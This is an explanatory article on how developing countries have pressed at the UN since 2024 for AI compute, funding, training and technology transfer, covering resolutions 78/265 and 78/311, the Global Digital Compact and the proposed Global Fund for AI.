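# Developing countries' demands for AI capacity building and technology transfer at the UN

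## The AI gap between countries and what the UN can do about it

Since 2024, developing countries have used the United Nations to ask for money, computing power, training and access to artificial intelligence (AI) technology, so that they can build and govern AI systems as well as buy them. Governments disagree about who should pay and whether the technology's owners have any duty to share it. The requests have shaped General Assembly resolutions, a proposal for a global fund and the UN's first meeting on AI governance. They are also relevant to draft treaties that researchers and campaigners have published but no state has adopted. These drafts would limit the most powerful AI systems and offer countries something in return.

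At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, the yearly session at which national leaders address the Assembly, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI. Four years earlier five had done so, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, whose closing remarks appear in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). AI drew more speakers than climate change or human rights. The count measures little beyond attention, since it gives the same weight to a delegation that spent one sentence on AI as to one that built its speech around it. Rahman also said many of the speakers wanted rules that address developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide.

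### How wide the gap is

Most of the best current figures come from a preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from a list recommended by the Secretary-General (United Nations). The members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. Their next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

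The gap is starkest in computing power, or compute. In 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China hosted 15 per cent, and all other countries together hosted 10 per cent. That 10 per cent includes Europe, Japan and South Korea, so developing countries other than China hosted even less. These figures exclude undisclosed clusters and count machines by location, not by who uses them. A company in Nairobi, for example, can rent a cluster in Virginia. But the supplier can end that access, and the Scientific Panel lists the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" among the problems that wider access would ease.

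AI models follow the same pattern. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, or about one in eight. Private companies made 91 per cent of all notable models. Further up the supply chain, single firms hold 80 per cent or more of some markets: ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan for production of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia of the United States for AI chip design. A country that wanted to build everything itself would have to replace all three companies.

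Unequal investment is widening the AI gap between countries. The panel's report includes a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will together make about $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023 and about three times what the rest of the world spends. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July that many developing countries "receive just a trickle" of private investment in AI.

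Skilled people are harder to count than chips. The Scientific Panel lists engineering talent among the inputs that a few firms in a few countries control, and adds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. One indirect measure is whether a country has a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had none, rising to 84 per cent among the least developed countries, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Many of the countries that do have a strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out.

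Language is another barrier, and more chips would not remove it. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test their systems in only a small fraction of them. The Scientific Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of them already have enough speakers online, digital tools and data for AI to serve them properly. The gap also affects safety. Models are more likely to produce unsafe output in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards designed around English-speaking users may miss local forms of abuse. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages.

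The gap in everyday use is smaller than the gap in production, which is almost wholly in two countries. Between April and June 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, a little under twice the 16.2 per cent in the Global South, the loose political name for developing countries. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) relays these figures from a Moroccan news site, which took them from a later brief by the panel. It also puts the share of people still offline at 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent in the July report, although Guterres gave the figure as one third in Shanghai. Much of what developing countries ask for at the UN concerns production and control, where the gap is widest.

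The AI gap between countries extends to rule-making. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

### What capacity consists of

The July report distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to influence how it develops. The Scientific Panel divides capacity into infrastructure, the ability to train and keep talented people, and a government's ability to understand and regulate the technology. These depend on one another. For example, a country that cannot test a model has little to contribute when others write testing standards, and its specialists have a reason to leave.

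Several of the report's cases show that access to AI is not enough on its own. In India, AI screening for diabetic retinopathy has reached more than 600,000 people and saved thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness, but it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment afterwards. In Türkiye, researchers ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and worked in steps did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but this effect was smaller among those who had used the tutoring system. Both groups had access to AI, and the difference between them was teaching design,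 which a donor cannot supply just by sending equipment.

In November 2026 the panel returned to the subject in a thematic brief on capacity building. Countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is therefore only one option, and the panel advises governments to choose based on the problem they want to solve and their resources. Results on any route depend on data, suitable compute, skills, working practices and institutions. Of these, work on data has the highest reuse value and currently attracts the least investment. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture,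 and that countries can use test sets made with native speakers to check how a system performs for their own populations.

The middle route relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A ministry can run such a model on its own machines, keep sensitive data in the country and adapt the model to a local language, and the producer cannot later cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the producer can neither detect nor prevent this. The Scientific Panel records both the benefits and the risks. Together they make it hard for any treaty to control dangerous models while also helping poorer countries.

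A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises the panel's advice, arguing that questions such as how a state should build compute or attract private investment are political, and that a commitment to balanced evidence does not remove the assumptions behind the answers. This criticism has some merit. The November brief plays down the need for frontier models, while the July report describes compute within a country's own borders as increasingly necessary for autonomy and leverage. A government that reads both could reasonably conclude that the cheaper routes leave it dependent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining an American think tank, describes the tension between governments' need for assessments that take political realities into account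 and scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

Needs also differ greatly from country to country. In the 2025 financing report the United Nations Secretary-General sorted them into five tiers.

| Tier | Name | Typical position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Unreliable power and connectivity, very little compute, few usable data sets, usually no strategy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government bodies; pilot projects in health, education and farming |
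| 2 | AI ready | A national data centre or similar cluster; start-ups beginning to appear |
| 3 | AI-enabled | National computing platforms and advanced cloud services; AI in wide use |
| 4 | AI developers | Large domestic compute; local institutions train foundation models |

To leave tier 0, a country needs what the report calls a minimum irreducible capacity, which means a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, a national strategy, and links to other countries. The report also makes an economic case for public money, because risk-adjusted returns in tiers 0 and 1 are often too low to attract enough investors. The first steps therefore depend on domestic revenue, aid or philanthropy. Development banks and private lenders become realistic sources in higher tiers.

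### Capacity building, technology transfer and "mutually agreed terms"

At the UN, capacity building means help that gives a country the skills, institutions, data and equipment to develop, use and govern AI itself. Examples include a course for regulators and a shared data centre. Technology transfer means passing on equipment, software, models, know-how or the rights to use them, whether by sale, licence, gift or joint work. The two overlap, but they raise different questions of ownership. A government can fund a training course from its own budget, but it usually cannot hand over a frontier model because a company owns it.

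When a UN resolution calls for technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms", technology moves only if its owner consents to the price and conditions. If a health ministry wants to run a company's closed model on its own servers, this wording leaves the company free to refuse or to set a price the ministry cannot pay. Without the phrase, the ministry can at least argue that the company's home government has promised to act. Defenders of the phrase reply that companies will invest less in technology they may have to give up, and that know-how is hard to transfer between unwilling partners.

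Developed and developing countries have argued over technology transfer for about fifty years. In 1974 developing countries won a General Assembly declaration on a New International Economic Order, which called for access to modern science and technology. Negotiators then worked for years on a UN code of conduct for technology transfer, but the talks stalled in 1985. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments compromised on transferring green technology on favourable terms, "including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". Developing countries got the reference to favourable terms, and developed countries got the condition that the terms be mutually agreed. The UN climate convention of the same year commits developed countries to promote and finance such transfers "as appropriate". The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property requires rich members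 to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but does not require the companies to transfer it. The argument resumed over vaccines, and when members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, they attached a footnote defining agreed transfer as "willingly undertaken". Diplomats who argue over the phrase "mutually agreed" in AI texts know this history well, and each side expects the wording of one resolution to become the starting point for the next.

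### What a resolution can do, and what needs a treaty

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. Under the UN Charter, it may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations, ask the Secretary-General for reports, and create new bodies. It has used all of these powers on AI. It recommended cooperation on capacity building in Resolution 78/311 of 2024 and created the Scientific Panel. It also requested the United Nations financing report in the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital technology that it adopted in September 2024.

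The General Assembly cannot order a state to share technology or to pay for another country's data centre. Member states are legally required to pay their share of the UN's own budget, which the Assembly sets, and that budget can cover a secretariat or a conference. Anything as large as a global AI fund depends on voluntary contributions. A resolution puts governments on record, gives UN agencies a mandate to act, and supplies language that later negotiators will quote, but it does not give a country a legal claim if the help never arrives.

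No global AI treaty is in force. Such a treaty would legally bind only the states that ratified it, and it could include fixed contributions, inspections and a procedure for disputes. But a clause that tells parties to "promote" technology transfer "as appropriate" may deliver less than a voluntary fund with money in it.

### The Group of 77

Developing countries do most of their bargaining at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven countries founded it in 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, and it now has 134 members. It issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China" because the group lists China as a member, while China describes itself as a supporter. The members make up more than two thirds of the General Assembly, so they can pass any resolution if they vote together. They still bargain over wording with countries they could outvote, because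 a vote cannot compel anyone to pay or to share technology, and apart from China the members have very few of the companies that build leading AI models.

The members have little in common as users of AI. They include Chad and Haiti as well as India, Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some need reliable electricity before they could use a data centre. The Gulf states can pay for advanced chips and worry more about whether the United States will let them buy any. China, which speaks alongside the group, produced about a third of the world's notable models in 2025 and stands to gain influence as a supplier if poorer countries build on its technology. A joint statement has to cover all of these interests, so outsiders can learn from it what the members agree to ask for, but less about what any one of them would accept in a deal.

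### Restraint in exchange for benefits

The draft AI treaties ask countries to accept limits on large training runs, on some kinds of research, or on AI chips that nobody monitors, and offer benefits in return. For a country with no frontier laboratory, such limits change little today but may close off a future option. The familiar model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV affirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Nearly every state joined, but many developing countries have complained ever since that suppliers' export controls undermine this promise. The complaint is partly explained by the treaty's text. Inspectors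 can check whether a state has diverted uranium, but Article IV specifies no sum, supplier or deadline, and the International Atomic Energy Agency pays for its technical help largely from voluntary contributions. A government considering a similar bargain over AI would have good reason to ask whether someone could check the benefits as closely as the limits.

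## The 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, its first on international cooperation to build AI capacity, without a vote. China led the drafting, and more than 140 states co-sponsored the text. The resolution mentions funding, training and technology transfer but not computing power, and the Assembly attached no funds to it.

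### From an American text to a Chinese one

The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted a little over three months before the one on capacity building. Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024 links "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 objectives that UN members set themselves for 2030. The American delegate told the Assembly that her country had worked on the wording with more than 120 others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The UN General Assembly's draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors when the United States tabled it, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and most of the European Union. By the day of adoption it had 123, including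 China, which joined at the last minute according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

China then wrote a resolution of its own. It held four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The draft of 25 June, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), listed 28 sponsors, half of them African. The sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but not the United States or any European Union member. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia sponsored both drafts when they were first tabled.

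Six days later the list had grown to more than 140, including, according to Bloomberg, the United States. The operative paragraphs, the numbered part of a resolution in which the Assembly acts or makes requests, did not change in those six days, so any bargaining over them took place before 25 June. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said afterwards that China had taken on board the "reasonable views" of other members, but did not say which ones.

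Xinhua describes the outcome as more than 140 countries "saying yes", but that figure counts sponsors. Adoption without a vote means only that no delegation objected strongly enough to ask for one. A delegation that dislikes a paragraph can stay silent or read out an explanation of its position. In the UN's summary of the meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, China's introduction is the only statement on the AI text. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the resolution fitted the vision the United States had set out in March, which is the closest the US came to explaining its position.

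### Fifteen paragraphs and their verbs

Diplomats judge the strength of each paragraph in a resolution by its opening verb. The General Assembly uses "decides" to create a body or commit itself to a course of action, and it usually uses "requests" to give the Secretary-General a task. "Calls upon" is an appeal, and "encourages" is a softer one. In the adopted text of resolution 78/311, the Assembly uses "calls upon" in six of the fifteen operative paragraphs, "encourages" in five and "decides" in none.

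Paragraph 1 has the firmest wording, in which the Assembly "resolves" to bridge the AI divide between and within countries and to step up cooperation on capacity building. It states a shared intention but assigns no task to any particular state, so no individual state can fail to comply with it.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly first encourages all member states, including developing countries, to write AI into their national development plans and to "make necessary investments". It then encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance, "including by drawing on voluntary cooperative initiatives". A developing country could cite this paragraph when asking a donor for money, but the paragraph sets no amount or deadline.

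The resolution's wording protects technology owners. Paragraph 5 only encourages states to increase cooperation, technology transfer is "on mutually agreed terms", and joint research laboratories are "voluntary". The paragraph appeals in particular to developed countries "and those developing countries in a position to do so". That last phrase lets China, which describes itself as a developing country, act as a donor without accepting the status or obligations of a developed one. It also lets rich countries argue that China and the Gulf states should pay too.

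The resolution covers training in the most detail. Paragraph 5 lists lifelong learning, personnel training, workforce skills, policy exchanges, courses, seminars and workshops. These are also the cheapest items for a donor to supply, and none requires a company to give up anything it owns.

The resolution does not contain the word "compute". Paragraph 4 calls on states to expand access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills", but the stated purpose is universal digital connectivity, which mainly means getting people online. A broad reading of "infrastructure" could include a data centre, but a donor that did not want to pay for one could just as easily cite the word "connectivity" to argue that the paragraph does not cover it.

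Some less noticed provisions are useful to poorer countries. In paragraph 7 the Assembly asks states to consider multilingual training data, particularly for large language models, and to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI. The Assembly also says in several places that help should follow the recipients' own "needs, policies and priorities". A government can cite that phrase to turn down a project designed around the donor's own suppliers.

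Under the resolution, the UN's own agencies are to help "within their respective mandates and resources", so they get no extra budget for this work. Fu, China's ambassador, told reporters that China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. Paragraph 12 more modestly supports a central and coordinating role for the UN in "international development cooperation", which it has had for decades and which no major power contests.

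The resolution sets no funding amount and no deadline for states to act, and it does not require any state to provide anything. It creates no body to collect requests, match them with offers or check what is delivered. Its one firm instruction, in paragraph 15, is for the Secretary-General to write a report.

### How it compares with the March resolution

On the points that cost money, the China-led text calls for less from rich countries than the American-led one does.

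| Point | Resolution 78/265 (US-led, March 2024) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led, July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | "Calls upon" states to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" finance | "Encourages" the international community to increase it |
| Technology transfer | Part of the same appeal, on mutually agreed terms | "Encourages" it, on mutually agreed terms |
| Compute | Names help to "harness data and compute resources" | No mention |
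| Business environment | "Recognizes the need" for collaboration to provide a non-discriminatory one | "Calls upon" the international community to provide one |
| Intellectual property | Operative clause on safeguards, including for copyright | Preamble only |
| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Emphasises that rights must be respected |
| Privacy | Several provisions | No mention |
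| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

Neither "calls upon" nor "encourages" binds anyone, so the difference between them should not be exaggerated. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in an international law journal, concludes that resolution 78/265 sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no treaty process and proposes no governance body. Vice President Kamala Harris, by contrast, called the resolution "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms". The note's assessment applies equally to the July text, which it describes as a U.S.-supported follow-up.

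Developing countries still had reasons to want a second resolution. In 78/265, the American resolution adopted in March, one long paragraph covers help for poorer countries, while another with seventeen sub-paragraphs deals mostly with safeguards, testing, transparency and national regulation. Resolution 78/311 is entirely about capacity building, and it led to a report to the Assembly on the particular difficulties of developing countries. Its preamble reaffirms 78/265, so a delegation can quote both, though 78/265 has the strongest available wording on technology transfer.

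Resolution 78/311 mentions intellectual property in only one preambular sentence, which says that states should enjoy equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI "while respecting intellectual property rights". These two aims conflict. A company that declines to license a model to a university in Dakar is exercising those rights, but it leaves the university with less equal opportunities. The sentence does not indicate which aim should take priority. The university could cite equal opportunities to support its request, while the company could cite both intellectual property rights and the phrase "mutually agreed terms" to justify refusing.

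The treatment of human rights also changed between March and July. In 78/265, the March resolution, the Assembly calls on states to stop using, or never adopt, any AI system that cannot comply with human rights law or that poses undue risk to those rights. It defines trustworthy systems as, among other things, "privacy preserving". The July text keeps respect for human rights in the definition but drops privacy. In paragraph 3, the Assembly emphasises that human rights and international law, "in particular the Charter of the United Nations", must be respected. The Charter also protects state sovereignty, which China and several of the first sponsors give great weight in human rights debates. The March wording is more useful to a person living under AI-assisted surveillance.

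Neither resolution covers military AI. The July preamble states that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Fu told reporters that military AI was also very important and that China would back a separate resolution on it. The exclusion made agreement easier in 2024, but it left open how to treat hardware and software with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips.

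### The "business environment" paragraph and chip controls

In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This wording takes its political meaning from American restrictions on China.

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. On 21 June 2024, four days before China tabled its draft, the US Treasury proposed a further rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu attacked the rule on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) quotes him calling such measures "sanctions" that would divide the world over AI standards and rules.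 He added that they did not foster an inclusive business environment, which tied them directly to paragraph 6.

His complaint that day was about investment, but the argument also applies to chips. An export control lets firms in one country buy a processor that firms in another cannot. If "non-discriminatory" means that a buyer's nationality should not matter, such a control breaks the norm. This also matters to developing countries other than China, because a licensing system that reaches beyond China can delay or block their purchases.

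However, the United States can use several gaps in the wording to defend its controls. The paragraph does not mention exports, investment or chips, and it does not define discrimination. It covers only the life cycle of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the resolution is confined to civilian uses. The United States justifies its controls largely by arguing that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, so it can argue that the controls fall outside the text. China can reply that the same chip can run a hospital's diagnostic software and that the controls block both uses. The text supports either reading, and no court or committee is responsible for deciding between them.

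A sentence in the preamble is similarly open to different readings. In it, the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all under American sanctions in 2024, regarded those sanctions as such actions. The United States considered its sanctions lawful, so on its reading the sentence did not refer to them.

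The United States could also hardly object to paragraph 6 because it had sponsored nearly the same wording in March and promoted it to 123 co-sponsors. Paragraph 9 of the American-led resolution (AGORA, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49*, 2024) already contained the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", in the middle of a long sentence about the private sector and after the mild verb "recognizes the need". China gave the phrase its own paragraph and introduced it with "calls upon".

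Joining also had few drawbacks for the United States. The resolution is not binding, and the Treasury went ahead with its rule. China had co-sponsored the American text in March, so refusing to return the gesture would have looked petty to the developing countries that both powers were courting. The drawback was political, since China can now quote a sentence against American controls from a resolution that the United States co-sponsored and, according to the UN's summary of the meeting, did not publicly distance itself from.

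### The report and the UN's follow-up

In paragraph 15, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report to its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to make recommendations. He was to do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", which rules out new money for the work. That wording also lets the Secretariat include its answer in a document it is already preparing, which makes a report under this paragraph hard to trace. The Assembly asked for only one report and did not put AI capacity building on the agenda of later sessions, so the resolution itself creates no occasion when states must account for what they have done.

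Two other reports by the Secretary-General, both from July 2025, cover some of the same ground but answer different requests. Governments asked for the first, the financing report with its five tiers of need, in the Global Digital Compact. The second, the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), follows up an older resolution on science and technology and went to the eightieth session. It includes a suggestion from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for a shared global AI infrastructure modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together because none wanted to build its equipment alone. UNCTAD also suggests regional centres of excellence, open data and open-source models, and a public disclosure system through which companies would report on their AI, as many already do on their environmental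 record.

The CERN idea addresses the demand for compute much more directly than anything in resolution 78/311, but it is also far more expensive. CERN works because its member states pay contributions under a treaty. A shared AI facility would need similarly steady income and rules on who may use the machines and for what, but the proposal leaves both unsettled.

The same report also gives examples of what UN bodies achieve within existing budgets. UNCTAD completed a pilot project in 2025 that helped officials in three African countries assess the effects of new technologies. Since 2020 it has run a research training programme with Okayama University in Japan, which has reached a little over 34 young women scientists from more than 12 developing countries. Neither is specifically about AI, and both may be valuable to participants. But if this is the usual scale of work without new funds,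 telling UN agencies to do more "within their respective mandates and resources" will benefit few people.

Two years after the resolution, António Guterres said that the next phase must turn commitments into practical support, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. He was speaking in July 2026, after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance.

### China's courses, action plan and Group of Friends

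China moved faster than the UN, mostly on training. On 3 September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, Guterres addressed a forum on AI capacity building in Shanghai, according to Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024). Later that month, at a meeting China and Zambia hosted in New York, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan covers digital infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, skills, data and safety. Its most measurable promise was to hold ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

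The name of China's plan echoes the phrase "artificial intelligence for good for all" in the preamble of resolution 78/311. Paragraph 13 of the resolution calls for action "through voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". A course that China designs, pays for and teaches is a voluntary initiative, so China can present its programme as implementing a UN decision.

In December 2024, China and Zambia set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at UN headquarters. Delegates from more than 80 countries and UN agencies attended the first meeting. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal association of states that share an interest in a subject. It has no legal powers and usually no budget. Members exchange information, agree on positions and prepare for later resolutions. This can help a small mission in New York with only one diplomat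 covering every technology file. It also gives the conveners a say over which topics come up.

Ten courses are few relative to the need. If each took 50 people, they would train 500 in total, fewer than four for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77. A few well-trained officials can still make a difference in a ministry that has none. But the target measures only the number of courses held, not whether participants stay in public service or learn to test a model or draft a procurement contract. Seminars also do not give participants computers to practise on.

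### Help, influence, or both

Bloomberg called the resolution "largely symbolic" and saw its importance mainly in the technology rivalry between China and the United States, with each trying to write the rules for AI and portray the other as destabilising. Beyond the text, critics who see a Chinese bid for influence can argue that officials who learn AI policy in Beijing or Shanghai may later favour Chinese standards and suppliers, and that states that benefit from Chinese programmes may be readier to support China when the UN debates export controls. Xinhua's own report partly supports this reading, saying that the resolution "fully embodies" the core principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

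China says it acted because the gap was widening. Fu told the Assembly that people in most countries, especially developing ones, had not yet been able to "truly access, use and benefit from AI". He also described the two 2024 resolutions as complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity building. The Chinese resolution partly supports his account. It mentions neither Xi's initiative nor any other Chinese programme, it takes much of its language from the American one from March, and the United States co-sponsored it. Bloomberg's suspicion also applies to both powers. The American resolution was an attempt to set the terms of debate too, and Western governments also train foreign officials in the hope of lasting ties.

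A donor's motives do not determine whether its training is any good. The more serious concern for a recipient is dependence, for instance if training covers only one country's cloud services or if a data centre comes with a maintenance contract that no local firm can take over. The resolution's language about national needs and priorities addresses this concern, but no one is responsible for applying it, so each government has to protect itself in its own negotiations.

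Zambia did not have to choose between the United States and China in 2024, because both wanted its support. It sponsored the American draft in March and the Chinese draft in June. With China, it then hosted the New York meeting in September and founded the Group of Friends in December.

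## The Global Digital Compact and the proposed Global Fund for AI

Resolution 78/311 did not settle how to fund AI capacity building. Less than three months later, in the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly asked for a report on voluntary ways to finance it. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in that report and later set a target of $3 billion. In late November 2026, about five weeks before he was due to leave office, the fund was still a proposal.

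### The Advisory Body's fund and network

The proposal for the fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of about 32 experts from governments, companies and civil society that started work in October 2023. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres supported all seven of the body's proposals: a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund, a capacity development network, an exchange for technical standards, a global data framework and a small AI office at the UN.

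The network would give researchers around the world computing resources and data sets, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*, while the fund would invest in compute and models. The Advisory Body said the fund's purpose was "to put a floor under the AI divide". With that floor, countries in every region should be able to understand what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The aim is modest, since a country can reach the floor and still be decades behind the United States or China.

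The Advisory Body wanted a new fund because it found no existing one with the scale and mandate for the job. The UN already has pooled funds, which combine money from several donors to pay for projects run by UN agencies. But the Advisory Body noted that these funds struggle to raise private money, have little expertise in AI and do not always pay anyone outside the UN system. A health ministry that wanted money to buy its own servers might therefore get a project run by a UN agency instead.

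*UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* reports that Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the body, warned that without the fund the world risked repeating its experience with climate change. In her view, rich countries had addressed climate change while leaving poorer ones unable to do the same. Climate finance also shows that countries can miss funding targets. Developed countries promised in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but by the OECD's count they met the target two years late.

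### What governments kept in the Compact

The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, days after the Advisory Body's final report. The G77 had entered the talks seeking finance, technology transfer and capacity building, as it does in most UN negotiations on technology. It made a definite gain on institutions, because governments committed to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which now exist. These bodies cost little compared with a data centre, and neither requires anyone to transfer technology.

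The commitments on capacity are softer. Member states support international partnerships for training and for access to open models, open training data and compute, and they promise to use existing UN mechanisms to build skills in high-performance computing. Unlike resolution 78/311, the Compact mentions compute, but it sets no quantity, supplier or deadline.

Paragraph 63 of the Compact, reproduced on the UN's *Objective 5.9* page, covers funding. In it, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund, and to submit them for the Assembly's consideration. The Assembly did not establish or endorse the fund, and a list of options would satisfy its request. The word "voluntary" rules out a levy or fixed national contributions. The paragraph also calls for more investment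 "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", which shifts the expectation to pay away from the governments that negotiated the text.

The Compact asks the Secretary-General to consult "potential contributors and the United Nations system", but not recipients. Donors can defend this on practical grounds, since a fund designed without them is likely to go unfunded. But a fund designed mainly with donors in mind may pay for what they like to give, such as leadership seminars, rather than what a country needs, such as a reliable power supply.

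The UN tracks its progress on the Compact through dated milestones. For the request for money in paragraph 63, it set only one, the submission of the report by 25 September 2025, and marked it complete before anyone had paid anything. The demand for training has a more concrete milestone, listed on the UN's *Objective 5.7* page, which is to train 10,000 people by the end of 2025 through the AI Skills Coalition, a UN-led group of training providers.

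### Needs, supply and a missing total

The financing report that Guterres submitted in July 2025 (A/79/966) gives priority to tier 0 countries because they still lack what the United Nations calls a minimum irreducible AI capacity. It also counts electricity and internet connections among the needs, since computers are of little use without them.

For a country in tier 0, this minimum centres in practice on a national AI institution that manages shared computers, runs training and works out which sectors need help. The institution would have a few computers of its own and rent cloud computing to supplement them. Its staff would adapt existing models, because building one from scratch costs too much. The government could then run trials in public services, write better-informed rules, collect its own data and give its specialists a reason to stay.

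Guterres expects this minimum to be about the same size in every country in the early stages, regardless of population or income. That should make its cost fairly easy to estimate, but the report gives no cost per country and no overall total. Its only figure for the fund is an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move "a cohort of countries" from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It does not give the number of countries in the cohort. If there were 20, each would get $50 million to $150 million. If the cohort included all 92 UN members in at least one of the UN's groups of vulnerable states (the least developed, the landlocked and the small island countries), each would get $11 million to $33 million. These sums would pay for very different programmes, and a finance ministry cannot tell from the report which the fund would offer.

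The report describes large funding announcements for AI and doubts about them. In early 2025, a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Several such announcements had no clear source of money, and many funds serve a single country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent offers. Adding more funds can also duplicate paperwork and lead to pilot projects that nobody pays to expand.

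### The financing options

The report's proposals range from ordinary grants to schemes that need new financial contracts. The last column lists the difficulties most likely to matter to a poor country or a hesitant donor.

| Option | How it works | Precedent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants | Governments and foundations pay into the fund, which pays for approved projects | UN trust funds | Depends on donors' budgets |
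| Transaction contribution | Large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions | Unitaid's airline ticket charge | Companies can refuse or stop |
| Digital asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services donate a small share of transactions | None given | Income would rise and fall with the market |
| Co-financing | Development bank loans add to the fund's grants | Existing bank lending | The recipient has to repay the loans |
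| Performance-based grants | The fund pays as a country reaches agreed milestones | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | The weakest countries need money before they can reach a milestone |
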